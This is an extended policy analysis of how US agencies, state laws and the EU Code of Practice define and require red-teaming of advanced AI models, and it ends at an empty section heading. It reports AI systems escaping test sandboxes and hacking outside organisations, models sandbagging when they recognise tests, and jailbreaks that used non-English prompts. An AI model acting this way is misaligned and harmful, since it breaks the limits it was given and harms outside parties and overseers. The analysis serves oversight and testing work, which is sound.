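NIST's guide to generative AI, AI 600-1, accompanies its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The guide lists 12 risks, including help with weapons, confident false statements, leaks of private data and harmful bias, and suggests actions to reduce them. It calls red-teaming "an evolving practice" and sorts exercises by who carries them out: members of the public, subject experts, both, or people working with AI. It recommends using diverse teams and analysing the results further before acting on them.

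This was only part of what Ee and colleagues had requested in their comment to NIST. They had also wanted a separate category for simulating a determined adversary. A developer worried about biological weapons could learn from AI 600-1 that experts and the public find different things, but not whether to have five biologists question the model or give teams of planners a week with it.

The draft, AI 800-1, deals in more depth with one kind of harm, the deliberate misuse of the most capable models. NIST's examples are weapons development, hacking and deceptive activity. Developers are to work out who might misuse a model and how, then use red-teaming to find out how easily those people could get around the safeguards. This begins to supply the threat model that the executive order had mostly left open. But both AI 800-1 and the revised version that NIST issued in January 2025 were only drafts.

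Together, the two documents helped most with threat models and choosing testers. Developers still had to decide how many hours to spend, what counted as a successful attack and which results should stop a release. NIST deliberately set no pass mark because its risk framework does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate.

NIST lists its work on the red-teaming assignment together with its work on two related tasks, evaluation guidance and test environments. The list includes the draft, a competition on generative AI, a pilot programme called ARIA, and the software, Dioptra, which measures how much certain attacks degrade a system's performance. Dioptra might show that doctored images make an image classifier less accurate, but that would not show whether someone can talk a chatbot into explaining how to make a bomb. NIST still described the red-teaming guidelines as in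 development.

### A trial with spoilers and recipes

NIST came closest to a worked example with ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). NIST said in an FAQ that the programme "partially addresses" one of the agency's assignments under the order. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) described red-teaming as a way to identify possible adverse outcomes, learn how they could occur and stress-test a model's safeguards.

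In its report on the pilot, NIST (2025) used a narrower definition of red-teaming, which was having people attack an application to see whether it kept to its guardrails. The guardrails were written lists of what the application could and could not tell a user. Developers had submitted applications for three tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals around a user's diet, and giving travel advice. These tasks were harmless stand-ins; a spoiler, for instance, represented private or dangerous information that an application should withhold.

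An application violated a guardrail if it released prohibited content or withheld permitted content. An application that refused to discuss the series at all would therefore fail, although it would appear safe in an exercise that counted only harmful replies.

After each red-teaming task, testers wrote down how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked, and rated the effort from 1 to 5. Unlike the DEF CON data, these answers can be used to calculate how often attacks succeeded, but the testers themselves judged whether an attack had worked.

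Scoring was difficult even with such mild material. In 741 cases across all forms of testing, NIST's annotators considered whether an application had violated a guardrail. They answered yes in 185 cases and no in 445, and could not tell in 111, or 15 per cent. Trained staff who cannot always recognise a forbidden recipe will probably have more trouble with a half-correct answer about a virus.

The pilot also compared red-teaming with two other methods, a short fixed list of prompts and ordinary use by members of the public. NIST combined the judgements into risk scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. It published these as examples and warned against comparing one application with another. Within each application, though, the methods disagreed:

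| Application | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel advice | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each method gave the highest score for a different application. The meal planner's 6.30 comes from only eight prompts, so it may not mean much. Still, a developer required only to red-team the meal planner would have reported roughly half the risk that the fixed prompts suggested.

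### The exercise at CAMLIS

The pilot was also the qualifying round for a more serious exercise. In August 2024, NIST and the non-profit Humane Intelligence invited anyone in the United States to compete online for a place on a red team (Axios, *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI*, 2024). *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' account, reports that 457 adults enrolled and attacked three language models using ARIA's scenarios. The organisers then drew the red team from the 30 highest scorers.

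The team met in October 2024 at the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS) in Arlington, Virginia. Four companies had volunteered products, and company representatives were in the room. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relays an August 2025 Wired story, lists the products as Meta's Llama model, the AI platform Anote, Synthesia's video avatar generator, and a security product from Robust Intelligence.

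The testers split into two teams and worked through a purpose-built interface. They tried to make each product misbehave in six of the ways described in AI 600-1, such as spreading disinformation or leaking personal data. They also judged whether NIST's categories were useful for red-teaming.

In two days they found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards. Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other products revealed personal data or gave guidance on cyberattacks. One participant, a humanities scholar who described the event in *Red Teaming 2*, was struck by how often plain language defeated the safeguards.

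The total of 139 is hard to interpret because it combines four very different products and cannot be turned into a rate without the number of failed attempts. The testers' finding that some categories were too vague to apply is more useful for anyone writing a method. One of the dangers tested was an unhealthy emotional bond between a user and a chatbot. Testers have to decide how affectionate a reply must be before it counts as a failure, and they may disagree.

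NIST could have used that verdict to rewrite the categories in public, but it never published the report. A participant confirmed this in *unofficial publication* (2025) and pointed to the timing, January 2025, when a new president took office. Several people told Wired that officials had held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. These explanations come mostly from unnamed people, and NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

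In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for the same kind of testing, according to The Decoder. The plan also directed NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. That October, Kennedy and colleagues described the exercise's sponsor as "an undisclosed U.S. government partner", although Axios had named NIST a year earlier. Other organisers can copy the exercise's recruitment and team structure, but cannot check the 139 findings or see which categories failed. NIST published its pilot report, which includes results on television spoilers, in November 2025, but the report on terrorism and personal data is not public.

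### The reporting rule and the end of the order

While NIST worked on the method, another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed a reporting rule in September 2024. It would apply to companies that were training models with more than 10^26 operations or running very large computing clusters. These companies would notify the bureau every quarter and then answer its questions, including questions about the results of red-team tests and what they had done to fix the problems.

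The rule would have settled who received the results and how often. But it used the order's broad definition of red-teaming and set no minimum test, so two companies could have reported on entirely different exercises. Officials might have learned a good deal from comparing the reports, but the rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The revocation left NIST's documents available but ended the federal reporting duty that companies could apply them to. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that Colorado, whose 2024 law had borrowed NIST's definition of red-teaming, repealed that law in May 2026 and passed a narrower one.

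The order is no longer in force, but its threshold of 10^26 operations remains the reference point for most state bills, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Legislators could copy the threshold into their bills, but NIST had not finished a test for them to copy.

### A classified test of hacking ability

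The White House returned to the idea of testing before release in spring 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted who could use its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said officials were considering an order under which such models would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe". CSIS describes this as the first time the administration had explored government review before deployment.

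Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, was milder. Companies may give the government access to a model for 30 days before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government networks, works with the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring the model's hacking ability. The order forbids agencies to make any of this a licensing requirement. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that the framework was complete and that the White House was discussing next steps.

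The scope is much narrower than in 2023, when the interim list of dangers also included biological weapons and self-replication. A narrow scope makes a common method easier to write, because testers can check whether a model broke into a computer but may disagree about whether an answer was discriminatory. The NSA also knows a lot about how real attackers work. The framework may therefore settle several things that every earlier US text had left open, such as the attacker's skill and the scoring.

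If so, outsiders will not be able to tell, because the benchmarks and the process for deciding which models count as "covered" are both classified. There are good reasons for secrecy, since published hacking tests could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass them. But a secret method cannot become a shared standard, as Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a former White House adviser, argues in Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, a collection of expert reactions. Steven Tiell adds that hospitals, utilities and state governments will have to act on assessments they cannot verify.

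Other contributors to the collection were more favourable. Kit Conklin preferred a voluntary process with strong confidentiality to a licensing system that might slow American companies down. Will LaRivee thought the order mostly formalised what Anthropic and OpenAI were already doing. Jen Roberts expected the NSA to learn how far each new model could go in an attack, which would inform both offensive and defensive American planning. That gives the agency a strong reason to test thoroughly, but it could also give it a reason to withhold some of its findings.

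Nitansha Bansal asked what would happen after a bad result. The order lets companies volunteer for the test but sets no consequence for failing it. Within ten days, the government had improvised one, after researchers reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models that could expose their full hacking abilities. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use the models, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

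Anthropic could not exclude foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off worldwide. According to Mills, the department exempted about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies from the Mythos restrictions on 26 June, and lifted all the controls four days later. A single red-team finding had kept two leading models off the market for most of the second half of June. Anthropic had no published standard for how serious a bypass had to be before the government would act, or how good a repair had to be afterwards. Without such a standard, the government used export controls because it already had the power to impose them.

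### What is left for CAISI

The new process overlaps with the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute at NIST. By June 2026, CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. These agreements are voluntary too. DeBlanc-Knowles points out that cyber evaluation had been part of CAISI's job, and that companies may no longer know which agency to approach about what.

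CAISI has meanwhile continued to work on method publicly. It helped design the analysis for a large red-teaming competition with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, and is to receive data on the attacks that participants submitted. NIST explains that competitions reveal what dedicated attackers can do against models that have learned to resist known attacks. Such models may do well on a fixed benchmark of last year's attacks but fail against new ones. If the NSA's classified process relies on a fixed set of tasks, it will need constant updating for the same reason.

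In February 2026, senators introduced a bill to put CAISI's role into law. Senator Young's office (2026) said the bill would authorise the centre to promote voluntary standards and create testbeds with the national laboratories. This would protect the work from another revocation but would not oblige developers to use the results.

### State laws that let developers write the plan

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Each developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; serious crimes, such as cyberattacks, that a model carries out with little human control; and loss of control over the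 model. Developers must also publish the results of their risk assessments and report serious incidents to the state.

Under the law, each developer chooses its own testing method, describes it in its framework and is then legally bound by that description. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, and Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, follow the same basic pattern. The Illinois disclosure duties begin on 1 January 2027.

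The three laws differ most over outside evaluators. The table follows CSIS's comparison.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test method | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Developer's choice |
| Outside evaluator | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | Optional, with the same disclosure | Required |
| History of the requirement | Legislators added it in July 2025 and later removed it | In the first version, but removed after fierce opposition | Kept in the final law |

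A Michigan bill would also require outside evaluators, but it is far from passing. A Massachusetts bill would leave them optional. In September 2026, a year after signing SB 53, Newsom issued an executive order to advance independent oversight, according to Mills.

The Illinois requirement is the strictest of the three, but its effect depends on what the evaluator has to check. If the evaluator only checks whether the developer followed its own framework, the audit can confirm that the company ran the tests it promised, for as long as it promised, and reported them honestly. It would not show whether the tests were any good, and two companies could both pass after doing very different amounts of work.

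The penalties may also discourage precision. A company that promises 200 hours of expert testing breaks the law if it stops at 190, and its lawyers are likely to notice that a company promising "appropriate" testing will rarely be found in violation. In a critique of SB 53, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that a developer could lawfully declare that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant, and could drop an inconvenient promise by publishing a new version of its framework. ARI also objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must wait for journalists, whistleblowers or its attorney general to become suspicious.

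ARI's extreme case is unlikely, since such a declaration would bring a large developer bad publicity. Superficial testing is a more realistic worry. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index of company safety practices, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities such as help with biological or cyber terrorism. The index predates SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and is meant to improve these practices.

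The state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations creates another gap. CSIS notes that only three models had passed it by May 2026, according to public estimates from the research group Epoch AI: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Mythos, which had just alarmed the White House, was not among them. The estimates may be wrong, because outsiders rarely know how much computing power a company used. But if they are roughly right, a developer can build a model with exceptional hacking ability without being covered by the state laws.

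Supporters consider the flexibility a strength. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. On this argument, the disclosures will also provide evidence for better rules later.

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), the first long assessment of California's progress. It describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and gives public bodies the means to verify their claims. A year after the law passed, verification was the less developed part, and the state still had to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it received enough information about serious incidents.

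Ziosi and colleagues also treat how much detail a framework must include as a design choice California has yet to make. This may be the most important remaining decision for red-teaming. If the state expects developers to give testing hours, access, testers' expertise and scoring rules, their frameworks could begin to resemble comparable methods. If it accepts general descriptions, the frameworks will probably stay as varied as the exercises of 2022 and 2023. The assessment is broadly sympathetic to the law. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the state report that first proposed the approach, and has since joined Anthropic.

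### Bills in Congress

Several federal bills would assign testing to someone other than the developer, though they differ on whom. Under the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 18 September 2026, it would be the NSA. Developers of the most powerful models would have to give the agency full access before release, so that it could assess the models' potential for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The bill would require the kind of review that Executive Order 14409 left voluntary, and would extend it to weapons.

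A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would create a risk evaluation programme in the Energy Department and require developers to submit information before deployment, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office. A bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would instead rely on independent auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Their bill puts one part of their earlier, broader draft, the Great American AI Act, into legislative text.

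In September, other senators were discussing a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Without an agreed method, a developer and the secretary could easily disagree about whether a red-teaming exercise was a reasonable step.

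The same week, a coalition that included ARI, Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). They asked Congress to let the government, not companies, set binding standards, to make independent audits mandatory, and not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. On 15 September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. Five days later, according to Mills, neither the American AI Security Act nor Obernolte and Trahan's broader draft had reached a floor vote.

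## How the EU Code of Practice and AI Office interpret "adversarial testing"

California, New York and Illinois let each developer choose its own test. The EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing, and the European Commission appointed independent experts to turn that requirement into instructions. After nine months, they produced the 40-page Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice. It sets out when signatories must test a model, what they must report and what their testers need, but does not prescribe any particular test.

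### A code now, standards later

Until a harmonised standard exists, developers can rely on a code of practice or prove compliance some other way. Under Article 56 (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), the AI Office and the AI Board assess whether a code covers the duties in the Act. The AI Office is the Commission body that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and the Board represents the member states. The Commission may then give the code "general validity within the Union" through a further legal act. So far, the Commission and the Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate voluntary tool.

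Signing the Code does not prove that a company has complied with the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that even following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the drafters called their chapter "a way of complying", which leaves room for other ways.

Officials may still measure companies against the Code even if they refuse to sign it. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler wrote in December 2026 that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed or to comply with the Code's three chapters "another way". Mätzler's firm represents GPAI providers in the EU, so this account of what officials are asking for is informed but unofficial.

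No harmonised standard for red-teaming or evaluating general-purpose models appears to exist yet, and neither of the two routes Mätzler describes includes one. In March 2025, the drafters expected the Code to serve "as a bridge" until a standard was adopted. The Code was still serving that purpose 17 months after it was published.

The chapter is more specific where it can draw on established standards. Its appendix on protecting models from theft names 802.1X, a technical standard for checking devices before they join a network, and encryption with at least 256-bit security. The appendix on model evaluations names no equivalent. Signatories may rely on international standards as far as these cover the chapter's provisions, and one suggested way to make a test reproducible is to use "technical model evaluation standards", but the chapter does not identify any.

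### What changed between the drafts

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* went out for comment in November 2024, and a second draft followed in December. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) appeared in March, after the drafters received 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. The Act called for a final text by 2 May 2025, but the Commission did not publish it until 10 July.

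The basic demand on testing hardly changed between the third draft in March and the final chapter in July. Under both, companies are to analyse each risk rigorously, use state-of-the-art model evaluations and consider how well their safeguards work. The drafters did cut the number of commitments for the most capable models from 16 to 10.

The more important decision was to leave out key performance indicators (KPIs), which would have given officials measures for judging how well a company was keeping its commitments. The third draft contained none, and the drafters warned people not to expect any in the final version. They strengthened the reporting duties instead. A possible reason is their drafting principle that requirements should be hard to circumvent, and that the Code should therefore avoid "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics".

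In red-teaming, for example, a better attacker can raise the failure rate of a chatbot that has not changed, as DeepMind's 2022 experiment showed. If the Code had capped successful attacks at 5 per cent, a company could have met the target by using a weaker attacker. Dropping the indicators removed that incentive, but it also left the AI Office without a common figure for comparing companies.

A few numbers remain in the final chapter. Evaluation teams should usually have at least 20 business days, testers can qualify with three years of relevant experience, and companies must submit at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. These numbers concern time, staff and paperwork, and none of them measures how well a model withstood attack.

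Critics also disagreed over how far the Code should reach. Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025) argued that the draft threatened to undermine the Act by going too far. Some of the legislators who had negotiated the Act had the opposite complaint. Their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary".

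The final text gave the legislators part of what they wanted. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider other risks, drawing on a list of examples that includes discrimination, hateful content, and risks to privacy and democratic processes. Each company then decides which of these other risks its model poses. Most of the papers that Feffer and colleagues reviewed dealt with harms such as hate speech. A signatory may therefore consider, and then leave out, the harms that red-teaming researchers had studied most.

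### When testing is due

Signatories promise both lighter and fuller assessments. The lighter ones, which may be automated, take place throughout a model's life at trigger points that the company chooses and justifies, such as reaching a certain amount of training compute or giving a new group of users access.

A company must complete the full assessment at least before it puts a model on the market. It identifies the risks, analyses them with the help of model evaluations, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again.

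The company must repeat the assessment if it has reason to believe that its case for releasing the model no longer holds, for example because the model has gained new tools or caused a serious incident, or because testing methods have improved markedly. If outside researchers publish a much stronger attack, a company may therefore have to reopen an assessment that was sound when it was made. The company must also send the AI Office an updated report every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions.

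One exception covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference, within a small margin, on lightweight benchmarks of dangerous abilities, and the company must know of no other reason to think it riskier. A model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference even if nobody tested it to the Code's standard. The exception matters more for smaller models than for the newest models they are released alongside, which usually outperform their predecessors.

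### Where red-teaming fits

Signatories must use methods appropriate to the model and the risk. The chapter gives eight examples:

- sets of questions and answers;
- task-based evaluations;
- benchmarks;
- "red-teaming and other methods of adversarial testing";
- human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without the model;
- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a bad trait in order to study it;
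- simulations;
- proxy evaluations, which use stand-ins for classified material.

The list only gives examples, so it does not require a company to red-team every risk. A company could test weapons knowledge mainly with question sets and manipulation mainly with simulations. But two other provisions make it hard to avoid attacking the model in some way.

One requires open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour and explore the limits of what the model can do. This resembles the exploratory exercises of 2022 and 2023, when testers often did not know what they would find.

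The other is about safeguards. Companies must evaluate how well these work "under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks or attackers fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals. How deeply they must test depends on how much the decision to release relies on the safeguards. If a model knows too little chemistry to help anyone make a nerve agent, its developer needs little evidence that the chemistry filter works. If the model does know enough, and the filter is the main reason the developer considers it safe, testers have to try hard to get past the filter.

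This is the closest the Code comes to explaining what adversarial testing is for. It is more useful than the Act's parenthetical remark about red-teaming because it connects the attack to a decision.

The chapter also uses "red-teaming" in its older sense. The security appendix says companies are to carry out "frequent red-teaming as appropriate" to check who can get into their networks and buildings. A company could therefore report both break-in tests and adversarial prompting to the same regulator as "red-teaming".

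### Rigour, elicitation and the attacker's resources

Appendix 3 sets the quality standard for the full evaluations. They must be accurate for the conditions of the test (internal validity), a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test (external validity), and reproducible.

The glossary suggests ways to demonstrate each quality, and several address weaknesses in the early exercises. Large enough samples and adequate statistical power would have helped RAND's study of biological attack planning. Reporting how often annotators agree would expose the kind of inconsistency that Anthropic found in 2022. But the Code sets no minimum sample size or level of agreement, so a company could report agreement as poor as Anthropic's and still argue that its evaluation was rigorous.

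Some testing methods are easier to reproduce than others. Another team can run the same benchmark with the same code and expect a similar score. It can also replay a successful jailbreak, but it cannot easily reproduce the trial and error by which a talented tester found it. A company that cares most about reproducibility might prefer fixed question sets to human attackers, although the requirement for open-ended testing limits how far it can rely on them.

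The rules on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability, are more demanding. Testers must use techniques that reduce the risk of underestimating the model, including when it deliberately performs badly because it recognises a test. They might give it more computing time, better tools or further training. At a minimum, they must be as capable at elicitation as the people likely to misuse the model in the scenario under study, and they must give the model tools that match those it will have in normal use.

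To apply this rule, a company first has to imagine an attacker, such as a criminal gang that uses the model to hack into hospital computers. If the gang could connect the model to hacking software and let it work for several days, then testers who only type questions into a chat window have not matched it. If the gang could also fine-tune the model, the testers should too. A company that imagines a less capable gang can run a much easier test.

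For protecting a model against theft, the Code of Practice defines "non-state external threats" as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to €1 million and substantial existing infrastructure, but no access to the target. It gives no comparable description of someone misusing the model. A similar profile for each of the four compulsory risks would have made different companies' red-teaming results much easier to compare.

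The rules would, however, have changed the choice between the two biological weapons tests that were possible under the US executive order. The cheaper test, in which biologists questioned a model with its safeguards on, could provide evidence about those safeguards. On its own it would probably not satisfy the Code, because evaluators also need adequate access to the version with the fewest safeguards and enough elicitation to show what it can do. The 20-day guideline would be less of an obstacle, because it covers designing, debugging and analysing the evaluation as well as running it, and the drafters called it appropriate for "most" cases.

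### Who decides what "state of the art" means

The phrase "at least state-of-the-art" applies to evaluations, elicitation and the methods for estimating risk. The glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is what providers of the most capable models accept at the time as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks.

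The second definition lets the industry set the baseline. If every leading developer tests for manipulation with a short questionnaire, the questionnaire could count as best practice. The state of the art has to go further, and because it includes research, a better method from a university or government institute should qualify. But no body is responsible for announcing when a new method has reached the forefront.

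The company therefore chooses the method initially, keeps a written justification, and hands this over if the AI Office asks. The AI Office can disagree, and signatories agree to read the chapter together with any guidance it issues. Until the AI Office has published such guidance or challenged enough companies, a developer cannot be sure which methods it will accept.

Under the Code, a company may use a less advanced method if that is enough to rule a risk out conclusively, so a weak model needs no elaborate study. A company may also use a new method that achieves equal or better safety more efficiently, and the drafters wanted such methods to count as advances in the state of the art. In Article 55, legislators asked for protocols that were both standardised and state of the art. The drafters of the Code focused on state-of-the-art methods and mostly left standardisation to future standards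 bodies.

The European Commission (2025) described the chapter as outlining "concrete state-of-the-art practices". This description fits the security appendix, which sets encryption requirements. For evaluations, the chapter gives the conditions a good test must meet, but not the practices for meeting them, which must be found elsewhere.

### From a result to a decision about release

A signatory must define risk tiers for each of the four compulsory risks before it looks at any results. The tiers must be measurable, be based on the model's capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not reached. The signatory must also explain how it uses the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory may not go ahead until it has fixed the problem and assessed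 the model again.

This is firmer than the Seoul commitments, under which companies only had to consider evaluation results "as appropriate". But companies still set the tiers and the margin. One company may deem a model unacceptable if it can help a biology graduate reproduce a known virus, while another may do so only if it can help an expert design a new one. The second company could then accept a model that the first would reject on the same test results.

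A company is allowed to express its final risk estimate as a word such as "moderate", a position on a grid of likelihood and harm, or a range of percentages and euros. An official cannot easily convert one format into another.

The reporting rules are the most specific part of the chapter for anyone checking a red-teaming exercise. By the time a model goes on the market, the company must normally give the AI Office a report that explains how it ran and scored each evaluation, how it elicited the model's abilities, and what access and resources the evaluators had. The report must also include random samples of inputs and outputs, and the company must supply more on request. Feffer and colleagues had wanted reports to state the resources used and the changes made as a result. Developers must now give a regulator most of what the public accounts of the early exercises left out.

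The public gets less information because companies publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. Companies may also withhold material from the AI Office if national security law requires it. That exception could become important for American developers, whose most serious hacking tests may now take place under the classified process in Executive Order 14409.

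### The Code against the seven items

| | What the chapter settles | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The most advanced versions, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use | Which versions matter for a particular risk |
| Threat model | Four compulsory risks; testers must match the relevant attackers | The scenarios and how capable the attackers are |
| Testers | Relevant expertise; outside evaluators as well as staff, with exceptions | Who they are and how many |
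| Effort | Adequate access and computing power; usually at least 20 business days | Hours, budget and elicitation techniques |
| Scoring | The company must explain it and show that the evaluation was rigorous | What counts as success and who judges it |
| Pass mark | Measurable tiers; no release if the risk is unacceptable | Where the tiers lie and how large the margin is |
| Report | Methods, results, resources and samples to the AI Office | How much detail to publish, within limits |

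Every row now has an entry, whereas the rows for effort and scoring were nearly empty for the laws and commitments of 2023 and 2024. CSET called the chapter the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The chapter is also much clearer than anything NIST finished under Executive Order 14110. The remaining weakness is that nearly all the entries in the middle column are conditions a method must meet, and two companies can meet them with very different tests.

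### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty to test has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate breaches, order corrections or impose fines until a year later (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). For models already on the market when the duty began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

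The AI Office can now demand documents under Article 91, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Refusing to answer a request for information is itself an offence (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

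The staff is small for such a task. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), published days before the powers took effect, put the evaluation unit at 36 people. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the AI Office has been recruiting, and according to Mätzler it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The lack of common scoring rules adds to the workload, because officials cannot just compare scores across reports and have to work out what each company did and whether it was good enough.

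The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler calls their title, "Simple request for information", misleading and notes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that Virkkunen would not name the recipients. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies received them.

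Two of the recipients were later identified as OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report from October, describes requests to both companies about incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Virkkunen said its requests dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

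These incidents show a difficulty with requiring strong elicitation, because a test meant to bring out a model's full hacking ability can itself become a cyberattack if containment fails. The Code requires sandboxes around models and suitable security during evaluations, but mainly to stop someone stealing a model or the model copying itself out, whereas the victims here were outsiders. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, although signatories of the Code have promised to assess risks during development as well as after release.

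The Commission has been more confident. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Recalling a model because of poor testing would give developers their first firm indication of what testing the AI Office considers inadequate.

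### The EU's own tests of GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5

The EU is also testing models itself. On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and was testing it (AFP, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, The New Indian Express, 2026). ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, so it can compare the two companies' strongest hacking models on the same tests, a comparison that neither company's own report can provide.

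The EU got access to Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). American export restrictions had interrupted European access in June. By the time ENISA could start testing, its version was out of date. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, with better cyber and biological abilities, on 1 September, but that ENISA did not have it. Tests of version 5 may therefore underestimate the newer model's abilities.

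BDM linked the tests to Article 55, which sets out what developers must do, but the Commission's power to evaluate models is in Article 92. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic for the access, so officials seem to have negotiated for it rather than ordered it. Negotiation may have been quicker than a legal fight, but it leaves unclear how much access the AI Office could insist on if a developer refused.

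ENISA's work could also help supply the missing standard. If it published its tasks, the attackers it assumed and its scoring rules, other evaluators could repeat the tests and developers would have a reference point. The case for secrecy is the same as for the classified American benchmarks, but ENISA could describe its method in general terms without releasing the tasks.

### Whose judgement the test reflects

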